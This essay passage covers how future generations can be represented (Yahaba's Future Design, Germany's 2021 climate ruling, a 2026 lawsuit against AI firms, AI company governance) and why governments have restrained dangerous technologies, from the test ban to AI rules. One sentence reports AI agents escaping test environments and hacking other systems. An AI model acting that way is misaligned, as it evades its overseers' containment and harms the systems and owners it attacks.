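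The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, tried the method on real policy in 2015. Residents formed groups to plan for 2060, and some groups imagined they were living in that year. The groups then negotiated a joint plan. Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations*, found that more than half of the agreed measures came from the groups speaking for 2060. Saijo (2020) writes in *Future Design* that the town later raised its water charges by 6%, with residents' support, to pay for maintaining the supply. This is encouraging because residents had to pay. But there was no comparison with a similar town that held no workshops, and many of the beneficiaries will be the residents' own children and grandchildren.

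A parliament could use the same method on the testing rule. Half of a citizens' panel could argue as people living in 2100, and members of parliament would hear both halves before voting. This would cost little and nobody would have to abolish it afterwards, but for the same reason it would protect future people only when members chose to listen.

### A court that protects future freedom

Unlike most of these bodies, courts can overrule a government. In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled part of the country's climate law unconstitutional. The law required a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 but did not specify in enough detail how emissions would be cut after that. Young Germans were among those who brought the case.

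The court began with an article of the constitution that obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, including for future generations. It interpreted this article as requiring Germany to become climate-neutral and do its share to limit global warming. Germany can therefore emit only a limited amount more carbon dioxide. The government's advisers had estimated this amount at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020, and the emissions the law allowed up to 2030 would use up most of it.

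Nearly everything people do causes emissions, from heating a flat to driving to work. If the country had almost nothing left to emit after 2030, the state would have to restrict people's lives drastically. The court therefore held that the law already endangered their freedom, because it would be too late to object once the restrictions arrived. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. Within months parliament went further, raising the 2030 target for cutting emissions to 65% and bringing climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

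No commissioner for future generations has achieved anything as clear as that. But the winners were already alive and would still be alive in the 2030s. The court recognised a general duty to later generations but did not give unborn people rights of their own. Complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal lost, and they could not rely on the argument about freedom because German restrictions would not apply to them. The ruling extended protection some decades into the future, mostly for Germans.

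A similar argument might work against the fast automation policy, under which AI systems take permanent control of most public decisions. A 20-year-old could say that the policy uses up her freedom in advance, because she will never be able to vote the systems out. Her case would be harder to prove than that of the climate complainants, who had an official figure for how much Germany could still emit. Nobody can measure how much control a country can hand to AI before it can no longer take that control back. The constitution also mentions the natural foundations of life but not AI.

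### The November 2026 lawsuit

In the United States, by contrast, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The complaint cites as evidence the companies' own warnings and examples of AI systems carrying out cyberattacks.

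The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. People mostly use the law against practices such as misleading advertising. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint names five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed.

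Private plaintiffs under this law have to show that they have lost money or property. Future people cannot do this, so they could benefit from the suit only as a side effect. The complaint's argument also doesn't rely on concern for future people. It describes products "that could kill us all", and a reader who cares only about her own family has good reason to object to those.

The suit has one advantage over the German case, which is that it targets the companies that build the models, whereas the German court could only tell a parliament to improve its law. But a judge may well think legislators should decide whether to freeze an entire industry. The legislature could also amend an ordinary statute much more easily than Germany could amend its constitution. Even a complete victory would bind only these companies, and Chinese developers would carry on.

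### Companies that promise to serve humanity

Some AI developers say they have bound themselves to act for humanity. OpenAI's *Charter* (2018) states that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, as a trustee does. But humanity can't sue OpenAI, so keeping the promise depended on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company.

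That board used its power on 17 November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nobody disputed its legal right to do so. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which offered them jobs. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

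It is unclear whether the board lost because financial interests outweighed the mission. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. Many employees may sincerely have thought that Altman served the mission better than the board did. The episode does show that a board with full legal control can lose to people who are free to leave, because most of an AI company's value can leave with them.

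OpenAI then planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the restructuring it completed that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company and appoints its directors. Investors' profits are no longer capped. The attorneys general secured a condition that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This condition matters more than the charter's language because public officials can enforce it. At the start, though, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

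The new company, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to do so. The people the mission is supposed to protect, including those in distant countries and future generations, have no standing to sue.

Anthropic has tried to solve the problem with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board and may not directly own its shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes how the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public combines the trust with founder control. Through a company of their own, the seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything except the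 directors the trust elects. They lose this control if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power does not expire, but the company can amend the arrangement.

Public shareholders will therefore have almost no way to force Anthropic to put profit first, which gives the mission better protection from investors than OpenAI's board had in 2023. The arrangement does not protect the public from the founders or the trustees if they misjudge what the mission requires. If the trust's directors halted a valuable model and the staff disagreed, the staff could also still leave, which is the threat that defeated OpenAI's board.

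### What employees did in 2026

Recently some employees have pushed in the opposite direction. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

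In late November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

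Resigning from a company whose shares may soon be worth a fortune is better evidence of conviction than signing a petition. But two departures from companies with thousands of employees do not show how most employees feel, and satisfied employees have no reason to tell a reporter. A company's mission could also still have some effect despite the resignations. For example, both companies were apparently holding back their strongest models, and Anthropic had already postponed training its next one.

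The missions seem to influence what the companies do but not determine it. A clearer test would be whether a company gave up a profitable release while its rivals went ahead, and kept to that decision for a year or more. Until then, employees may be the most effective enforcers of a mission, since they know what the models can do and the company cannot easily replace them. The power this gives them also makes them an unreliable safeguard. In 2023 they used it to bring back a chief executive, and nobody outside the company could overrule them.

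### Who may speak for the absent

The Welsh commissioner's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050. She thanks the people of 2026: "Because you were bold, the air is clean." The adults who wrote her lines had her praise the policies they favour, and unlike a real constituent, she cannot write back to complain.

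Anybody can claim the support of people who do not exist yet. An AI executive might say that people in 2400 need superintelligence soon, so that their ancestors survive to have children, while a campaigner might say that the same people need it banned. People in 2400 can't confirm either claim, and whichever side has more money will probably be heard more often.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that a family of ideologies that includes longtermism drives the race to build human-level AI. They trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics, and say that a wealthy few use talk of benefiting humanity to justify systems that harm people who are already badly off. The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that longtermism draws attention away from the economic and political arrangements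 that cause suffering today, and that this suits the rich people who fund it.

Part of this criticism is weak. An idea's origin does not show that it is wrong, and the broken glass in Parfit's example would injure the child regardless of who first made the argument. People outside a rich elite also care about future people. In the American surveys, those who cared most about the far future cared no less about living strangers. Many who invoke humanity's survival, including the nonprofits in San Francisco, are trying to restrain AI companies.

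The charge about power is much stronger. Seven founders with 50.1% of the votes are a narrow elite, and they did not ask humanity before undertaking to act for its long-term benefit. Even if they mean well, the objection stands, because nobody can dismiss them.

Defenders of representation can reply that ministers and executives already make decisions that future people will have to live with, and have less reason to consider those people if nobody represents them. The law also accepts representatives for people who cannot instruct them, such as a guardian for a baby who inherits a house. A judge supervises the guardian, who may not buy the house cheaply for himself. The baby will grow up and can then sue a dishonest guardian, but by 2400 today's representatives will be dead, so living people need to supervise them more closely than a judge supervises a guardian.

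One safeguard is to limit what the representative may argue for. Nobody knows what music or government people in 2400 will like, but they will almost certainly not want to die in a catastrophe, and will want to be able to reverse decisions that turn out badly. A representative limited to those two interests could object to an untested model or to permanent AI control of public institutions, but could not claim that future people's interests require a particular tax rate or enormous sacrifices from the living. Shulman and Thornley worried that longtermism in general could require such sacrifices.

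It would be better to require support from several parties to appoint the representative than to rely on a two-thirds vote, which, as Hungary shows, is not enough when one party has two-thirds of the seats. She should serve a single fixed term. Parliament should set her budget several years ahead, so that ministers cannot cut funding for an investigation they find awkward. She and her staff should own no shares in AI companies and accept no money from them. A panel of citizens, chosen by lot and including people from poorer neighbourhoods, could question her in public each year and recommend her removal. If the country builds frontier models, the panel should also hear from people abroad, who bear much of the risk.

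The representative's powers should be stronger than the Welsh commissioner's but should not include a veto. For the testing rule, she might be able to demand the testers' results, delay a vote to repeal the rule by three months, and ask a court to intervene if a minister ignored the law. Parliament could still overrule her by a public vote, with its reasons on the record. Company missions also need someone outside the company to enforce them, and the conditions that the two attorneys general placed on OpenAI are a useful start. A law could let a public official sue a developer that breaks its promise to humanity, so enforcement would no longer depend on the developer's own shareholders, trustees or staff.

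## Checking what has moved governments to restrain dangerous technologies

Governments have restrained dangerous technologies, and their leaders usually said they were acting for all of humanity. For some of these decisions, historians can compare leaders' speeches with records of private meetings. If universal moral concern was the main motive, we would expect officials to have mentioned it in private too, and some to have accepted restraint even when their own country stood to lose.

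Private records don't always reveal why officials acted. A minister who worries about harm to foreigners may talk only about national security when speaking to generals, because that is what will persuade them. So it also helps to ask whether self-interest would have led to the same decision.

### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. One American explosion in 1954 was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to the death of a crew member. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how fear of fallout led to influential protest movements around the world. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space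 and under water, but not underground.

Some of the best-known evidence about fallout came from children's teeth. Researchers in St. Louis tested them for strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bones and teeth. *Incisors in the heartland* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) reports that children born there in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. It also reports that Eric Reiss, a physician on the project, testified to the Senate in favour of the treaty. He must have relied on earlier results, because children born in 1963 would not have started losing their baby teeth until about 1969. *St. Louis Baby Tooth* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health) says that President Kennedy cited the survey when he signed the treaty.

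In public, Kennedy came close to expressing universal moral concern. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he said everyone should care if fallout deformed even one child, including one born long after his listeners had died, and he objected that the tests polluted every nation's air without its consent. But most of his other reasons were about security. He wanted to reduce tension with the Soviet Union and stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and he thought an unlimited arms race would make Americans less safe. He expected other countries to keep to the treaty out of self-interest.

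American officials talked a lot in private about their country's image. In 1954 President Eisenhower told his advisers that a pause in testing would put pressure on the Russians, and complained, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Kennedy's advisers worried more about China, which was close to building a bomb. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* cites an official who recalled that Kennedy would have considered "politically dangerous moves" to make China comply with the treaty.

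The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seems to have had China in mind too. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, reported from Moscow that Khrushchev hoped to isolate China as the only country refusing to cooperate on a subject that stirred strong feelings in poorer nations (U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*). U.S. Senator John Pastore hoped the treaty might give the Chinese a "moral inhibition" about testing, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum for the Record*. Both hopes depended on other people caring about nuclear tests, so public feeling affected the superpowers' calculations even if their leaders did not share it. Much of that feeling may have been partial, however, since a mother in St. Louis who sent in her son's tooth was presumably worried about her son.

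Self-interest was probably enough to produce the treaty the superpowers signed. It let both keep developing weapons underground, and the American military chiefs accepted it only on conditions that included further testing. A ban on all tests would have restrained both countries much more, but they could not agree on inspections. Kennedy was prepared to consider five or six a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev had at one point offered two or three. This failure shows that concern for humanity was not strong enough to overcome distrust, even when the two sides differed by only a few inspections a year. It does not prove that nobody cared about humanity, because an impartial president might also have refused a ban that the other side could secretly break.

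### Biological weapons nobody expected to need

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. Its preamble says that using them would be "repugnant to the conscience of mankind".

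The private reasons were more practical. A 1969 review, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, found that no country was known to consider biological weapons an important part of its security. The weapons also decayed, so the United States had to keep replacing them. Fresh stocks of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year. Speechwriter William Safire later recalled Nixon saying that America would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

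The United States sacrificed little by giving up biological weapons, which its armed forces hardly wanted. It also had a selfish reason to discourage other countries from having them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that biological weapons could become a cheap way for weaker countries to threaten the United States, which already had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones.

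The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention had no inspectors to check their claim. Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons were useful and kept developing them despite a promise made for the sake of mankind.

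AI companies and armed forces expect frontier models to be extremely useful, so a general limit on AI would be much harder to agree on and enforce than Nixon's decision was. The case is more encouraging for narrow rules, such as limits on a model's ability to design pathogens. No respectable company earns much from that ability, and governments have good selfish reasons to keep it from everyone else.

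### Ozone, climate and the cost of acting alone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They damage the ozone layer, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. The protocol required a 50% cut by 1998, and later agreements required a complete phase-out.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) argues that the American government pushed for the Montreal Protocol mainly because Americans would gain from it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that complying would cost the United States $21 billion, while the benefits to Americans would be $3,575 billion if every country joined. If the United States complied alone, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion, or about 65 times the cost. When Reagan's officials disagreed about whether to support strict controls, the president's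 economic advisers helped settle the argument with a study showing that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost.

Companies' positions fit this explanation. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had called their link to ozone loss speculative. By 1986 it was making progress on substitutes and supported an international limit. Britain resisted strict controls while Imperial Chemical Industries stood to lose from them, and warmed to them once the company saw a market for alternatives. Poorer countries had less to gain, partly because skin cancer mostly affects people with light skin. They joined after negotiators gave them ten extra years to comply and a fund that started at $400 million.

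The United States and Europe swapped roles on climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for rich countries, and influential studies suggested that it would cost Americans more than they would gain, even if everyone complied. President George W. Bush rejected it, citing a 95–0 vote in the Senate. Campaigners could appeal to future generations just as sincerely on climate as on ozone, so the contrast suggests that the expected cost mattered more than the moral argument. But the two problems differ in other ways. A spray can is much easier to replace than a power station, and skin cancer is easier to picture than a warmer century. The Environmental Law Reporter's version of Sunstein's article summarises a reply by Daniel Magraw, who thinks that the comparison plays down such differences and that governments may act for reasons beyond costs and benefits.

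The calculation of American self-interest also contained a moral assumption. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, reports that officials adopted a principle of "intergenerational neutrality", which made the case for regulation overwhelming. The EPA was counting skin cancer deaths up to 2165, so the result depended heavily on the discount rate. If the benefits arrived, on average, a century after the costs, adding about 4.3 percentage points to the yearly discount rate would have eliminated the entire net gain from the United States acting alone.

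When officials counted a death in 2100 the same as a death in 1987, they used universal concern as a standard, although Sunstein notes that the future people they counted were Americans. The protocol did not depend entirely on that standard. Sunstein builds on a Canadian study to estimate the worldwide effects up to 2060, and finds that the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials alone ($459 billion) exceeded the costs ($235 billion). But a government that discounted the future more steeply might have been much less eager to lead.

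American officials largely accepted an estimate of deaths from ozone depletion, but no agency has an estimate for AI that both sides accept, so the case for the testing rule still depends on whose estimate a parliament believes. The Montreal Protocol may be more useful as a model of enforcement. It restricted trade with countries that did not join, so a producer could not escape the rules simply by moving abroad.

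### The nuclear taboo

Self-interest is a weaker explanation for why no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains why the superpowers did not attack each other, but the United States also refrained from using nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, against enemies that had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral prohibition developed after Hiroshima and came to restrain American leaders. Some thought using the weapons would be wrong, while others had no moral objection but expected condemnation at home and abroad.

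Her best evidence comes from officials who resented the prohibition. In 1953 Dulles told colleagues that they would have to destroy the taboo on using atomic weapons. He was complaining in private that the taboo restricted American strategy, so he had no reason to invoke it to look good, as a politician might in public.

Some scholars doubt that the non-use of nuclear weapons amounts to a taboo. T. V. Paul calls it a tradition, which leaders follow partly to protect their reputation and avoid setting a precedent that others might copy. Military commanders also found few suitable targets for nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam. In a 2013 study, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when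 it was twice as likely to work. In a later experiment by Sagan and Valentino, about 60% approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city to spare 20,000 American soldiers, whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or two million.

These answers are hard to reconcile with a strong taboo among the American public, let alone with universal moral concern. But the respondents were imagining a war and did not have to give the order, and Tannenwald's argument is mainly about leaders. Her work still supports the limited conclusion that a moral rule can restrain people who do not believe in it if they expect others to enforce it.

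A rule of this kind is easier to enforce when everyone can see when someone breaks it. Everyone would know if a nuclear weapon exploded over a city, but a company can train a dangerous model in secret. The clearest candidate for an AI taboo is letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Both had selfish reasons to want this, since a faulty launch system in either country could have killed them and their families.

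### Motives behind AI rules since 2023

Historians do not yet have private records like these for AI, so they must rely mostly on what governments say and which rules they are willing to enforce. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, a nonbinding statement that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI and spoke of benefits for all.

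The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does impose obligations. Its first article mentions the European single market, innovation, health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. Lawmakers were therefore protecting consumers and citizens and making it easier for companies to trade across Europe under one set of rules. The act exempts purely military systems and does not stop European companies from exporting systems that are illegal at home. A legislature with universal concern would have found both omissions hard to defend.

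The act has stronger powers behind it than any appeal to humanity. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). In early December, Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Although the law was written for people in Europe, these powers could protect people everywhere if a company fixes a model for all its customers.

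American policy has relied more on national security. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that let developers voluntarily give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls exist to protect American security and foreign policy, so the government did not need to claim that it was acting for humanity. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose details of the voluntary arrangement. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether officials were worried about a catastrophe, Chinese competition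 or something else.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI mention national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, and require content to uphold "core socialist values". Its recent language is broader. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*). The same month the government promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). A Chinese official could favour such rules out of concern for humanity, or because an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control.

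The most universal language came from the United Nations in September 2026. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. France had not signed the call for mandatory testing that Finland helped to lead, so even leaders who used similar language did not accept the same commitments. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks, yet he told governments to license AI companies if they wanted "to protect their citizens". He evidently expected an appeal to national interest to persuade them more than an appeal to humanity.

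Armies that expect to need autonomous weapons have a much stronger reason to delay restraints than Nixon had with germ weapons. Campaigners have stressed the danger to civilians and the indignity of letting a machine decide whom to kill. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments in Geneva agreed to start drawing up rules for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States wanted a slower path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia also resisted binding rules.

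### Small groups with universal motives

Self-interest can explain why a government accepted a proposal, but not why the proposal existed. Someone had to collect the teeth in St. Louis before a senator could hear about them, and the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina had to discover the threat to the ozone layer in 1974 before the EPA could estimate the harm to Americans. On this reading, a few people with wide moral concern find the problem and draft a solution, and governments adopt it later for their own reasons.

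The history of biological weapons offers some support for this. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists policy papers that circulated privately while the government was deciding. One, from January 1970, is about toxins (poisons that living things produce), and Nixon extended his ban to toxins the following month. The timing suggests that outside advice helped, but it cannot show that he would have decided differently without it. It is also unclear whether Meselson was moved by concern for all of humanity, since his arguments were largely about American interests.

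The Test Ban is a less comfortable example for campaigners, many of whom wanted to end all nuclear tests. John McCone, who ran the American nuclear weapons programme as head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to continue testing. Burr and Montford's documents show that in January 1959 he proposed banning tests in the atmosphere and allowing them underground. Dulles told him that abandoning the comprehensive ban was politically impossible. The protesters made fallout an urgent issue, but four years later the superpowers adopted something very like McCone's plan.

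Campaigners for AI rules face the same risk. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the Bletchley summit followed within six months. In September 2026, Aguirre's institute co-sponsored a forum with six governments and others. Ministers there called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, two months before the Geneva decision. The campaigners probably helped put both subjects on the agenda, but the Geneva talks could produce a weak text that suits the armies with the most advanced drones.

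### When few people aim at a good outcome

In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes surviving (avoiding extinction or a permanent loss of human control) from flourishing (how good the future is if humanity survives). Most people have both selfish and moral reasons to avoid a catastrophe in their own lifetime, but far fewer have a reason to care whether the distant future is excellent or merely acceptable.

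MacAskill thinks the second goal may matter more. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it does, would achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would then add 20% of 10%, or 2% of that value. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would add 80% of 90%, or 72%. The numbers are illustrative, and MacAskill is unsure whether anyone can do much to improve the far future. But if he is roughly right, ordinary self-interest most reliably supports reducing the risk to survival, which is the smaller of the two gains.

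In the same series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a remote island. The ship might arrive because the island is large or because the crew navigates well. Even if most of the crew has other plans, a few could get there in a small boat. Similarly, people who aim at a good future might get much of what they want by bargaining with people who care about other things.

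The history gives this idea some support. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries that wanted to protect the ozone layer paid poorer ones to help, and the poorer ones did not need to have the same motives. Kennedy won his generals' support for the partial test ban by promising to keep testing underground. A small group of legislators who cared about future people could likewise support a colleague's factory subsidy in exchange for her vote on AI testing.

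Bargaining works only for people who have something to offer. People born in 2400 cannot withhold their cooperation, as poorer countries could by refusing to sign the Montreal Protocol, so someone alive today has to bargain on their behalf. A committed minority is therefore most valuable where nobody else has a reason to act. Self-interest may persuade a government to test AI models for weapons capabilities that could kill its voters next year. It gives the government much less reason to stop AI systems from gradually taking permanent control of public institutions if those voters will live comfortably until they die. Bargaining can also favour ruthless people. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss how threats can force people with good aims to give up a great deal to prevent something worse.

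### How much a few cases can prove

The cases show that governments can accept restraint without universal moral concern, since American self-interest was sufficient for the Montreal Protocol. They also show that a government may sign a treaty in the name of mankind and then break it, as the Soviet Union did by building more biological weapons.

These cases cannot show that concern for distant people made no difference. When a government has several reasons for the same decision, its records rarely show what it would have done without one of them. Without the protests about fallout, Kennedy might still have signed the Test Ban Treaty, or he might have given in to the generals.

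The selection of cases is also biased. People remember the Test Ban and the Montreal Protocol because governments agreed to them. A fair test would include the many proposals that failed. It would also need more records from Moscow and Beijing, since most of the private evidence here is American. Ozone and climate have similar moral arguments but very different costs, so comparing them helps show how much cost matters. To measure the effect of universal concern, researchers would need two cases where restraint cost about the same but the public or its leaders cared much more about outsiders in one than in the other.
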